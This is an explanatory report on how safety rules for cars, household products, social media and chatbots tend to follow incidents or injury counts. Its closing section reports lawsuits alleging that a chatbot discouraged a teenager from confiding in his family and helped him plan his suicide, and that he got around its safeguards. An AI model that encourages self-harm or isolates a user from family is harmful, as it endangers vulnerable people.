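Concealed door handles follow the older pattern, in which rules come after deaths. Many electric cars have flush handles and electric latches, which can stop working if a crash cuts the power. The mechanical release inside may be hard to find. Claims Journal's *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules After Deaths* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, counts at least 15 deaths in a dozen crashes where neither the occupants of a burning Tesla nor their rescuers could open the doors. According to the report, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had insisted on electric doors after staff raised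 possible safety concerns.

Almost every car once had a door handle that worked without electricity, so the remedy for electronic doors that lose power existed before the hazard did. Federal rules cover locks, latches and hinges, but according to Scientific American's *Tesla’s electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules*, they do not specify where an emergency release must be or how clearly a manufacturer must label it. An engineer in California petitioned NHTSA for a new standard in November 2025, and the agency agreed in July 2026 to start work on one. The head of the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, does not expect manufacturers to have to comply before 2030.

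Contrary to its usual practice, NHTSA refused a separate request for a defect investigation into the 2022 Tesla Model 3 because it thought a rule would deal with the issue better. China is using both recalls and rules. Popa (2026), in *China is recalling millions of EVs because the emergency release blends into*, reports a recall of more than 4 million vehicles, 2.98 million of them Teslas, because people cannot easily find the emergency releases. Chinese regulators have also drafted rules that would require outside handles to work mechanically. Potter, in *China Could Fully Stop Production Of Cars With Hidden Door Handles*, says these would apply to new designs from January 2027. In a publicised case in October 2025, bystanders in Chengdu could not open the doors of a burning Xiaomi car, so China did not act without an incident.

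Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the driver fails to, came about very differently, through a promise that no particular crash seems to have prompted. In 2016 twenty carmakers told NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, that they would fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now met the last target, for heavier pickups and vans. No federal rule on automatic braking has yet taken effect.

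But the promise was easy to meet, because a system could qualify by slowing the car by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 miles per hour. Many current systems do much better, partly because IIHS publishes crash-prevention ratings. The federal rule, which NHTSA issued in 2024, is far stricter. It requires cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in the dark. This is closer to what Congress intended in 1966 than any of the eight rules of 2003 to 2013.

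On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move large manufacturers' deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 2031. The technology has improved less than expected, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, and in tests of 2025 models the systems struggled at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called this "an unnecessary delay". The group found the decision especially hard to understand because the government is also trying to speed up the introduction of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking.

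## Household products, from refrigerator doors to medicine caps

Police and insurers keep records of car injuries on public roads, but household products injure people at home, usually one or two at a time, and for much of the twentieth century nobody in the US kept a national count. CPSC (2022), a review by the Consumer Product Safety Commission of its first 50 years, linked consumer products to nearly 51,000 American deaths in 2019. Few of those deaths could have caused a scandal, and most involved familiar products, which left little role for foresight. Much of the safety law in this field came instead from doctors and officials who counted ordinary injuries until legislators took notice.

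### Poison labels without a disaster

In the early 1900s many American homes kept lye, a strong alkali for clearing drains and making soap, in containers with no proper warning. Children who swallowed it burned their throats, and the scars could leave them unable to eat. Chevalier Jackson, a throat surgeon in Pennsylvania, treated many of these children and spent years campaigning for warning labels. He collected case records, won the support of the American Medical Association and lobbied state legislatures, then Congress. The Federal Caustic Poison Act of 1927 required lye and other listed corrosive substances to carry a poison label and first-aid instructions.

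No mass poisoning preceded the lye law, so it counts against the usual story, running from the exposés of 1906 to the elixir deaths of 1937, that Congress acted only after an outcry. The law did need a determined campaigner, as James Q. Wilson's account of entrepreneurial politics would predict. But manufacturers only had to print a label, and that light burden may be why the law could pass without a disaster. In 1960 Congress extended warning labels to other hazardous household substances, again without a single famous poisoning.

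But a toddler cannot read a label. Protecting small children from a careless adult usually means changing the product.

### Trapped behind the latch

Until the late 1950s, most refrigerators closed with a latch that nobody could open from inside. Children climbed in while playing, often into discarded refrigerators, and suffocated. *Children Die In Refrigerators* (1958), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, covered three such deaths on one day in California and Montreal.

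In its October 1956 *Preliminary Report on a Study of Child Behavior*, the National Bureau of Standards, a US government laboratory, acknowledged that few children died in refrigerators compared with other accidents. It attributed the public's interest over the previous two years to the "appalling spectacle" of helpless children suffocating. A series of small, horrible incidents therefore helped move Congress, as a single memorable disaster might have.

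Congress first asked manufacturers to add a release inside the door, then held hearings on a law. In 1955 a House subcommittee told the Bureau to work out a standard with the manufacturers' trade association. The two agreed on almost everything except how hard a trapped child could push. Late that year, researchers asked about 60 nursery-school children to push as hard as they could against the door of a box painted to look like a red "Santa Claus chimney". Many could not push with 10 pounds of force, and the engineers thought it would be difficult to build a refrigerator door that opened so easily.

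The subcommittee wanted a more realistic test. In the summer of 1956, researchers led 201 children, nearly all aged two to five, to a plywood playhouse with a compartment the size of a refrigerator. A cartoon on the inside wall lured each child into the compartment, then the door closed and it went dark. The researchers watched through an infrared viewer and did not let any child cry for as long as three minutes. Manufacturers supplied three of the release devices and paid $15,000 towards the study.

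| Release device | Children tested | Share who escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Door that opens with an 18-pound push | 31 | 29% |
| Door that opens with a 12-pound push | 32 | 66% |
| Luminous ring that the child must push | 41 | 17% |
| Doorknob that the child can turn, push or pull | 50 | 68% |
| Floor panel that slides when the child pushes against anything | 16 | 75% |

The other 31 children tried a device that only measured force. Strength was only part of the problem, since many children pulled the luminous ring when they needed to push it. The doorknob worked better, partly because they already knew how to use one. Some children screamed and made no effort to get out, and a few sat quietly for up to 15 minutes, apparently waiting for the cartoon to resume. Among children aged 30 months or under, none of the 13 with a push door got out, and only two of the eight with a doorknob did.

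President Eisenhower signed the Refrigerator Safety Act on 2 August 1956, nine days after formal testing began, so Congress had committed itself to a remedy before anyone knew what would work. The Act, as it appears in the U.S. Code (2017), gave manufacturers a year and 90 days to comply once the government published a standard. That standard, which Lexaris reproduces, allows either a knob or a door that opens with no more than 15 pounds of force at the latch edge. No child in the experiment had tried a 15-pound door, but judging by the results at 12 and 18 pounds, perhaps half would have escaped, and hardly any of the youngest. Bain, Faegre and Wyly (1958) published the full study in *Pediatrics* in October 1958, the month the standard took effect.

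Most manufacturers met the standard by replacing the latch with a magnetic seal. A magnet is also simpler than a latch, so they might well have switched eventually without a law.

The Act did not cover refrigerators that people already owned. CPSC recorded 96 deaths from 1973 to 1984, about eight a year, and warned owners of old latch models to take the doors off. Even the newest of these refrigerators were about 15 years old when that count began. A latch refrigerator in a busy kitchen is fairly safe, because it is full of shelves and food and adults are nearby. It is much more dangerous once it has been emptied and left in a yard, so some of the worst years may come long after production ends. By 2022 the Commission knew of only two deaths in the previous 25 years, the later one in 2007. The Act also applied only to household refrigerators, and CPSC received reports of children suffocating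 in freezers, clothes dryers, picnic coolers and the ice boxes of camper vans.

### Medicine caps and what they achieved

Paediatricians in the 1950s regularly treated small children who had swallowed aspirin, some of it flavoured like sweets. Chicago opened the first US poison control centre in 1953, and as other cities opened their own, the centres' records showed which products children were swallowing. By the early 1960s about 450 American children under five were dying of accidental poisoning each year. Manufacturers agreed to limit bottles of children's aspirin to 36 tablets, so that a child who emptied one would be less likely to die.

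In 1967 Henri Breault, a paediatrician in Windsor, Ontario, introduced a cap that opened only if the user pushed down while turning it. Doctors tried such caps in local schemes in Canada and the US and reported large falls in poisonings. In 1970 Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act, which let officials require special packaging for dangerous household substances. The Act's definition, which *Chasing red herrings* reproduces in a study of medicine vials, covers packaging that is significantly difficult for children under five to open but not difficult for normal adults, with an explicit allowance that some children will succeed.

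Officials turned this into a performance standard. In the original test, 200 children aged 42 to 51 months had five minutes to open a package. A tester then showed them how and gave them five more minutes, and they could use their teeth. The package passed if at least 85% of the children failed to open it before the demonstration, at least 80% still hadn't opened it by the end, and at least 90% of adults could open and close it. The adults in the original test were all 45 or younger. Many older people struggled with the caps and left them off, so in 1995 the Commission changed the rules to test people aged 50 to 70.

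The best evidence that the caps saved lives comes from *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs* (Rodgers, 1996), by an economist at the Commission. Rodgers calculated the yearly death rate of children under five from swallowing these drugs from 1964 to 1992, then used a regression to compare the years before and after the packaging rule for prescription drugs began in 1974. The regression adjusted for changes in how many drugs people took and for the long-term trend towards safety. Child-resistant packaging was associated with 1.40 fewer deaths per million children each year, which was 45% below the rate the model projected without it. That comes to about 460 fewer deaths over 19 years, with a range of roughly 280 to 640 based on the margin of error in the yearly figure.

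In a similar study of aspirin, the reduction was 34%. Caps did less for aspirin, probably because the smaller bottles had already reduced the danger.

The raw totals make the caps look more effective than they were. CPSC counted 216 poisoning deaths among children under five in 1972, 67 in 1982 and 36 in 2015. But the number had already fallen by about half in the decade before 1972. If it had kept falling at that rate, there would have been around 104 deaths in 1982, not 67. On this rough comparison, the decline sped up after the packaging rules, but most of it might have happened anyway. CPSC also warns that its totals include deaths that no cap could have prevented, such as those from illegal drugs. In 2015, half of the 36 deaths were classified under narcotics and hallucinogens.

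The economist Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that safety caps had no clear benefit for aspirin, partly because they made parents feel safe enough to leave medicines within reach or caps off. Some parents surely did this, but Rodgers's results suggest that it did not cancel out the benefit for prescription drugs, since the death rates would include any children who died because of careless storage.

Medicine caps are the clearest example in this section of a safety measure that came from counts of child poisonings, since no particular child's death prompted Congress to act. They are also evidence against the view that industry acts before regulators do, because the caps annoy adult buyers and few companies used them before the rules required them.

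### How the Commission counts and what it can do

In 1967 Congress set up a temporary National Commission on Product Safety to find out how many people household products were hurting. Its final report, in 1970, estimated 20 million injuries a year, including 110,000 permanent disabilities and 30,000 deaths. Congress responded in 1972 by creating the Consumer Product Safety Commission, with the power to write standards, ban products and order recalls.

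The new agency needed better figures than a one-off estimate, so since the 1970s it has collected records from a sample of hospital emergency departments, now about 100, chosen to represent the whole country. Staff read each patient's record and note which product was involved. If each hospital in the sample represents 50 like it, and 12 people go to those hospitals in a year with burns from the invented heater, the Commission would estimate 600 burns nationwide. This works well for common injuries, but a product that kills three people a year would probably never appear in the sample. For rare harms the Commission relies on death certificates, complaints and companies, which must report a potentially dangerous defect within 24 hours of learning about it.

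Injury counts don't automatically lead to a rule, because since 1981 the Consumer Product Safety Commission has had to defer to voluntary standards when they are adequate. Voluntary standards can work. Baby walkers sent more than 25,000 children to emergency departments in 1992, mostly after falls down stairs, and only about 3,100 in 2020. The Commission's review mentions its 2010 rule alongside this decline, but most of the drop came earlier, after manufacturers adopted a voluntary standard in 1997 for walkers that stop at the edge of a step.

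A proposed safety rule for table saws, by contrast, never became law. In 2003 the inventor of a saw that senses skin and stops the blade within milliseconds asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to require the technology. Manufacturers objected that this would make cheap saws much more expensive and give the inventor a monopoly through patents. The Commission eventually proposed a rule that it estimated would prevent or lessen 49,176 injuries a year. As with pedestrian deaths, no single injury made the subject urgent.

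Recalls are quicker than rules because the Commission normally negotiates them with the company. It negotiated 333 in the 2024 financial year, covering 41 million products, according to the National Consumers League (2026), a campaign group. The law usually requires the Commission to consult a company before naming its product in public, which can keep people from hearing about an incident.

### Toys, batteries and children with names

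Incidents did lead to some household safety laws. In June 2007 an American company recalled about 1.5 million Thomas & Friends toys because factories in China had used lead paint. Mattel recalled millions more toys that August, some for lead and many more for small magnets that could come loose. In August 2008, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act almost unanimously. It set strict limits on lead, made companies pay independent laboratories to test children's products, gave the Consumer Product Safety Commission more money, and raised fines.

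Lead paint on toys had been illegal since 1978, so the danger was already known and the scandal exposed poor enforcement. The recalls also caught most of the toys before anyone could show that they had poisoned a child. As with Love Canal, fear may have led lawmakers to go too far. The lead limits applied to products such as children's motorcycles and books, and Congress had to relax some of the limits in 2011.

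The same Act, passed in 2008, required federal standards for cribs and other baby products in a section named after Danny Keysar, a toddler in Chicago. He died in 1998 when a portable crib collapsed on his neck. The manufacturer had recalled the crib five years earlier, but nobody had told his childminder. His parents founded a campaign group and waited ten years for the standards. His death had prompted the proposal, but the toy scandal created the political opportunity to pass it.

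Reese's Law took less time. Reese Hamsmith, an 18-month-old in Texas, died in December 2020 after swallowing a button battery from a remote control. If such a battery lodges in the throat, it drives a current through the wet tissue, producing a caustic chemical that burns the tissue within hours. Her mother campaigned for a law, and 20 months after Reese's death President Biden signed one requiring battery compartments that small children cannot open. This danger, too, was already known. Doctors had run a national hotline for swallowed batteries since 1982, and a Senate bill on the subject had failed in 2011. The Commission based its rule on an existing standard from Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation.

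Regulation can be slow even when a victim's family is prominent. In 2002 seven-year-old Virginia Graeme Baker, the granddaughter of a former Secretary of State, drowned when the suction of a hot-tub drain held her under water. Congress did not require safer drain covers until December 2007, and by then another girl had suffered terrible injuries on a wading-pool drain.

These cases look quick or slow depending on the date you count from. The dates in the second column are approximate, and in some cases people knew earlier.

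| Measure | Hazard documented by | Event that prompted the law | Law | Years from hazard | Years from event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator doors | 1954 | No single event | 1956 | 2 | – |
| Medicine caps | 1953 | No single event | 1970 | 17 | – |
| Independent tests for toys | 1978 | Recalls in 2007 | 2008 | 30 | 1 |
| Drain covers | 1982 | A death in 2002 | 2007 | 25 | 5 |
| Battery compartments | 1982 | A death in 2020 | 2022 | 40 | 2 |
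| Table-saw brakes | 2003 | None | None | – | – |

Congress acted within one to five years of the event, but the laws that followed a scandal or a named child's case took longer, measured from when the hazard arose, than the two that did not. Scandals don't necessarily cause the delay. A hazard that legislators deal with early has less time to produce a famous victim, so laws that follow such a case mostly address hazards for which statistics had failed to prompt action. Six well-known cases can't show how often that happens, and table saws suggest that some hazards lead to neither a scandal nor a law.

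### The Commission in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the five-member Commission, although the law allowed a president to remove them only for neglect or misconduct. They had recently voted to publish a proposed standard for the lithium-ion batteries in e-bikes and scooters, according to the law firm Covington's *The CPSC Under Presidential Control* (2026). All five commissioners supported the substance of the proposal, but the two who remained withdrew it from public comment and sent it to the White House for review. That review delayed it by most of a year, while the batteries continued to cause fires.

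The three fired CPSC commissioners sued and briefly got their jobs back. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in a separate case that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. An appeals court upheld the commissioners' dismissals in September, and a judge closed their case on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer's *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026).

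In August 2025 the Commission dropped the table-saw proposal and three others that rested largely on injury counts. Two of the others concerned off-road vehicles, and the third would have banned certain cans of cleaning gas that people inhale to get high, which the Commission had linked to more than 1,000 deaths between 2012 and 2021. The Commission's new leaders said the proposals failed to advance safety. The National Consumers League replied that the Commission's own analyses had found large net benefits.

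The Commission also withdrew its guidance on the dollar value of a life saved, which had set a higher value for children. The value used can affect whether deaths lead to a rule. If a measure costs $150 million and saves ten children each year, it fails a cost-benefit test at $10 million a life and passes at $20 million.

By the summer of 2026 the Commission had only one member, Acting Chairman Peter Feldman, and doubtful authority to make rules. Two new commissioners restored the quorum on 8 September, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). The agency has requested $135 million for 2027, 10% less than in 2025, and 459 staff, compared with about 539 in 2022. The administration also wants to move the agency's work into the Department of Health and Human Services.

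Feldman points to record enforcement, and the agency is still investing in its injury data. Mondaq's *CPSC Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Plan* describes a project that uses AI to sort electronic health records and incident reports so that staff can spot new hazards sooner. But Covington expects the agency to keep focusing on recalls and penalties and to write few new rules. Recalls address one product at a time, usually after something has gone wrong, so household safety in the US is likely to depend more on incidents than it did when the Commission used injury counts to write standards.

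## Children's protections on social media and chatbots

Nobody has counted the harm that social media does to children the way hospitals can count burns from heaters, because depression and eating disorders have many causes and a patient's record rarely shows which apps they used. Researchers have had more success counting the protections that companies add.

The best count of changes meant to improve children's privacy or safety on these platforms is in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024), a report by a former deputy commissioner at the UK's privacy regulator. Wood searched for announcements by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, and found 128 changes between 2017 and early 2024, 61 of them by Meta. Of the total, 63 were defaults, which protect a child without anyone having to do anything. Another 37 were tools, such as parental controls, which somebody has to find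 and switch on. The rest gave children information or support, such as screen-time reminders or ways to report abuse.

The companies announced 42 of these changes in 2021, more than in any other year. That September, Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code took full effect.

### The UK design code

The code has 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use. For example, a service must give children high privacy settings unless it has a compelling reason not to. Of the 63 defaults Wood counted, only 12 came before 2021. Another 25 came that year, 21 of them in the summer or early autumn. In July, for instance, Instagram began making new accounts private for users under 16, or under 18 in some countries.

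Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, got the code into a data protection bill in December 2017, more than a year before a child's death made social media a national scandal in Britain. No disaster led to the code. If Wood is right, the largest increase in protections in the period owes more to a clause in a technical bill than to any incident. The code was not strictly anticipatory, though, because children were already being harmed online.

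The evidence that the code caused the changes is mostly their timing. Wood found only five references to legislation in the companies' announcements, none of them to the code. Wood also asked 50 companies what they had changed and why, but only eight replied. The study did not record incidents, so it can't show whether the changes followed scandals as closely as they followed laws. Wood and the report's publisher also had an interest in the answer. Wood used to work for the regulator that wrote the code, and the publisher is a joint centre of the London School of Economics (LSE) and the 5Rights Foundation, a campaigning charity that Kidron chairs.

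In a separate American count, *UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment*, Mootz and Blocker credited the code with 91 changes on six platforms between 2018 and 2023. This does not settle the matter, because they included only changes that brought a platform closer to the code, which would make the code look influential whatever the companies' reasons were. Wood also took a few changes from their list, so the two counts are not fully independent. Countries without a code would make a useful comparison, but companies often respond to one country's law by making a change worldwide.

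The biggest scandal of 2021, a leak of Meta's internal research, is unlikely to explain the new defaults for teenagers at Instagram, Google and TikTok, because all three had announced them before the story broke in mid-September. Other pressures are harder to rule out. In May, for example, 44 US attorneys general publicly asked Meta to drop its plan for a children's version of Instagram.

### From defaults to parental controls

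Wood repeated the study for 2024 to 2026. 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives* (2026) summarises the results, which cover 108 changes across 70 platforms, including games and chatbots. Only five platforms replied to requests for information this time. Among the four companies in the first study, tools had overtaken defaults as the most common kind of change. Defaults were still the most common kind on the other platforms, mainly because many had started checking users' ages.

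The shift may be less worrying than it sounds, because the study counts new measures, so a fall in new defaults doesn't mean that anyone removed the old ones. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests that the big companies had already built most of their defaults, while newer companies were catching up. But Posos Devrani also thinks the companies are choosing measures that are easy to announce and hard to check. Under the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, a company that follows the official codes of practice has met its legal duty, so it has little reason to do more.

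A parental control protects a child only if a parent uses it. Suppose 10% of teenagers switch off a default that blocks messages from strangers, and 10% have parents who switch on a parental control that does the same thing. The default protects 90% of teenagers and the parental control protects 10%, but Wood's method counts each as one change. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) notes that there is little independently audited evidence on how many families use parental controls or whether they work.

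### Molly Russell and Instagram's rules on self-harm

The clearest case of an incident changing a platform's rules began with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died by suicide in November 2017. Her family found she had been looking at posts about depression and self-harm, but few other people knew of this until her father spoke to the BBC in January 2019. About two weeks later, Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm and said it would keep milder material out of search results and recommendations. In October, it extended the ban to drawings and memes.

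Instagram had known of the hazard for years. It had banned posts that encouraged self-harm since 2012, but it let people share images of their own injuries, partly because some experts thought this could help them find support. The remedy was to tighten this existing rule, which Instagram could have done at any time. Publicity was the new factor in January 2019, since Molly had died 14 months earlier.

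The effect on the law was slower and less direct. The British government had promised legislation on online safety in May 2018, before the interview, but Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until October 2023. In 2022, a coroner concluded that online content had contributed to Molly's death. Of the 16,300 posts she had saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months, about 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Her father became one of the best-known campaigners for the Act. As with the American oil spill law of 1990, a proposal already existed and a publicised harm helped keep it from being dropped.

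It is less clear that the 2019 ban worked. In 2024 the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar set up a private network of fake Instagram accounts, some posing as children, and shared 85 self-harm images of increasing severity over a month. Instagram removed none of them. Meta replied that it takes down millions of such posts, most before anyone reports them. Both accounts could be true, because the number of posts removed doesn't show how many the company missed.

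### The leak of Meta's research

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal Meta documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. One slide from 2019 said that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure referred to girls who already had such issues, and it relied on their own reports, which cannot establish cause. Meta pointed out that on 11 of the 12 problems in the same research, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

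Within two weeks Meta paused its plans for Instagram Kids, a version for children under 13. The case is unusual because the leak concerned harm to teenagers on an existing product, and the company responded by holding back a different one. The pause may have done little for younger children. Meta had argued that they were on Instagram anyway, and many still use services meant for older people. CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026) reports research by Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, which found that 84% of children aged 8 to 12 used at least one of five large services with a minimum age of 13.

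The largest redesign came three years after the leak, in September 2024, when Instagram introduced Teen Accounts. These are private by default, restrict messages from strangers and mute notifications overnight. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. No new incident prompted the change, but dozens of states had sued Meta the year before, and the announcement came a day before a House committee was due to consider a children's online safety bill. The lawsuits can be traced back to the leak. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that the states' investigation followed the *Journal*'s articles.

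Sometimes bad press leads a company to change a product much faster, without a lawsuit. In April 2024, Snap set a feature that ranked how close a paying user was to each friend to be off by default, after reports that it made children anxious.

### What Meta knew

The states and families who sued obtained internal records that would otherwise have stayed private. The plaintiffs selected passages to support their case, and Meta says those passages misrepresent its work. The passages are still better evidence of what would have happened without the incidents than anything available for most older products, because they show which remedies people at the company discussed and why managers rejected them.

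According to a filing made public in November 2025, Instagram's researchers were considering making all teenagers' accounts private in 2019. The company's growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million teenage users a year as a result, and Meta did not go ahead at the time. The states' lawsuits also describe a dispute over filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Meta removed them in 2019, and some executives wanted the ban to be permanent. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, refused in 2020 on the grounds that people wanted the filters and nobody had shown that they did harm.

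| Protection on Instagram | Meta had tried or considered it by | When it became a default or a rule for teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Private accounts | 2019 | 2021 for new users under 16, 2024 for all under 16 |
| Hidden "like" counts | 2019 | 2026 settlement |
| No cosmetic surgery filters | 2019 | 2026 settlement |

In all three cases the remedy existed years before teenagers got it, as the trigger view predicts. The industry-first view explains these cases poorly. Car buyers will pay for stability control, but Instagram is free to use, and a feature that gets teenagers to spend less time on it reduces the company's advertising income.

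In 2021 Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to Meta as a consultant, surveyed Instagram users. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Béjar sent the findings to Mark Zuckerberg that October. Meta therefore had something close to the injury counts that led to child-resistant medicine caps, but no outside official could see the findings until Béjar went public in 2023.

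### The trials of 2026

Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Families suing social media companies therefore challenged the design of the apps, especially autoplay and "infinite scroll", which continually loads new posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta the day before, over harm to children's mental health and safety. Meta is contesting both verdicts and says that no single app can explain teenagers' mental health.

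Few juries have decided such cases since, and thousands of lawsuits remain. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026), and the first school district settled with every company. A second Los Angeles trial began in late October with two teenage plaintiffs. Meta settled with both, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap did the same on 2 November.

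The most important outcome so far is Meta's settlement with 47 states, announced on 26 August, eight days into a federal trial in Oakland. Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years, which works out at less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year. It admitted no wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18:

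- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during the school day, by default
- no "like" counts and no cosmetic surgery filters
- stronger age checks, and an independent auditor who can take concerns to the states

If rival platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta also keeps about 30% of the money unless YouTube and TikTok adopt such measures and pay a comparable sum. These clauses address an obstacle to voluntary safety measures. If Instagram alone sends teenagers away after an hour, many will open TikTok, so Meta will lose advertising revenue and those teenagers won't sleep any longer than before.

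ABC News' *Meta’s new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026) points out that some protections remain optional. A teenager must choose to turn off autoplay or see posts in chronological order. Béjar, the first witness in Oakland, said Meta should be judged on "effectiveness, not effort." He objected that Meta can still define what counts as harm, but approved of the age checks because they come with targets and outside tests.

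The settlement also avoids a legal problem. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports critics' concern that some of the terms would have been unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged many state laws, and in 2023 a court blocked California's own version of the design code. NHTSA's early rules for cars also faced setbacks in court.

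### Do the features work?

In September 2025, Béjar and academics at New York University and Northeastern University, along with several campaign groups, published the most detailed independent test of Instagram's safety features. They used test accounts to try 47 of the features Meta had announced for teenagers. They judged that eight worked as described, nine worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer available. For example, they could still find some self-harm material by misspelling a search term.

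Meta called the report misleading and said that teenagers in its protected accounts saw less sensitive content and received fewer unwanted messages. The testers were hardly neutral, since some of the groups, including the charity founded by Molly Russell's family, were led by bereaved parents. The testers were also looking for ways around each feature, so the results don't show how often an ordinary teenager gets past one. But a feature that had stopped working would still count in full in Wood's tally, which is a serious weakness in any tally of announcements.

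Age checks have spread further than most protections. Of the 70 platforms in Wood's second study, 46 used at least one method, most often software that estimates age from a face. Eleven relied entirely on users to state their age. Posos Devrani cites a survey that the charity Internet Matters conducted after new UK rules took effect in July 2025. Almost half of children said the checks were easy to bypass, and about a third said they had done so. More than a quarter of parents had let them.

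Surveys of children have not yet found much improvement. Internet Matters' *Children’s Wellbeing in a Digital World* (2026) reports no significant shift in children's experiences of online harm. Despite its title, 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* says the evidence indicates children's safety has not yet significantly improved. Neither finding proves that the protections failed, because risks may have grown at the same time. The American settlement could provide a better test because Meta says its new limits will apply only in the US. Researchers will be able to compare American teenagers with those elsewhere, which they could not do when companies introduced changes worldwide.

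### How much harm is there?

Researchers disagree about whether social media harms children enough to justify these measures. The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are the main reason teenagers' mental health worsened in many countries from the early 2010s. Critics, including the psychologists Candice Odgers and Andrew Przybylski, reply that Haidt has mostly shown that two trends coincided. Odgers reviewed 40 studies in 2020 and found no evidence of cause and effect, and a later analysis of 72 countries did not link the spread of Facebook to worse wellbeing.

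Some studies do find a causal effect on mental health. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this to estimate its effect on students. They found that depression and anxiety rose after it arrived. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it comes from college students using a much simpler website, so it is weak evidence of how TikTok affects 13-year-olds.

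Small average effects also leave room for both sides to be partly right. Suppose that 10% of a country's four million teenagers would be depressed without social media, and that social media raises this to 11%, or 40,000 more teenagers. A trial would need roughly 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and most studies are far smaller. A typical study could therefore find no clear effect whether the true effect is zero or large enough to matter to a health minister.

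DSIT (2026), a January report by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, acknowledged a lack of high-quality causal evidence on social media, smartphones and chatbots. Five months later the government said it would ban social media companies from offering their services to under-16s. DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) reports that more than 116,000 people responded to a consultation and that nine in ten parents backed a ban. The ban should take effect in spring 2027. Platforms will also have to turn off autoplay and personalised feeds by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can turn them back on.

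Australia acted first, passing a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts in November 2024. Platforms had to comply from 10 December 2025 or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. The law does not punish children or parents. In January 2026 the regulator said companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, although some children have several accounts and others open new ones. LifeLab, a health programme at the University of Southampton, has interviewed 14-year-olds about living under the ban, but there has been little time to measure any effect on mental health.

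Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, began drafting a state ban after his wife read Haidt's book and told him to do something about it. Bereaved parents and a newspaper campaign then helped make it a national issue, but no single death explains the Australian law. Haidt's book drew public attention to a trend in the statistics, roughly as Nader's had to road deaths, although this time much of the public was persuaded before the researchers were.

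### Chatbots

Companies have added protections to chatbots in a similar order, but over months instead of years. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October. It announced new protections the same day, including a message directing users to a suicide helpline when they mentioned self-harm. That December it introduced a separate, more cautious model for teenagers. In November 2025, after more lawsuits and the start of a federal inquiry, it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. It agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026.

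The second well-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. On the day of the lawsuit, the company acknowledged that those safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

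OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days later. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. In January 2026 OpenAI also began using software to estimate which users are under 18, so it could apply stricter settings to them.

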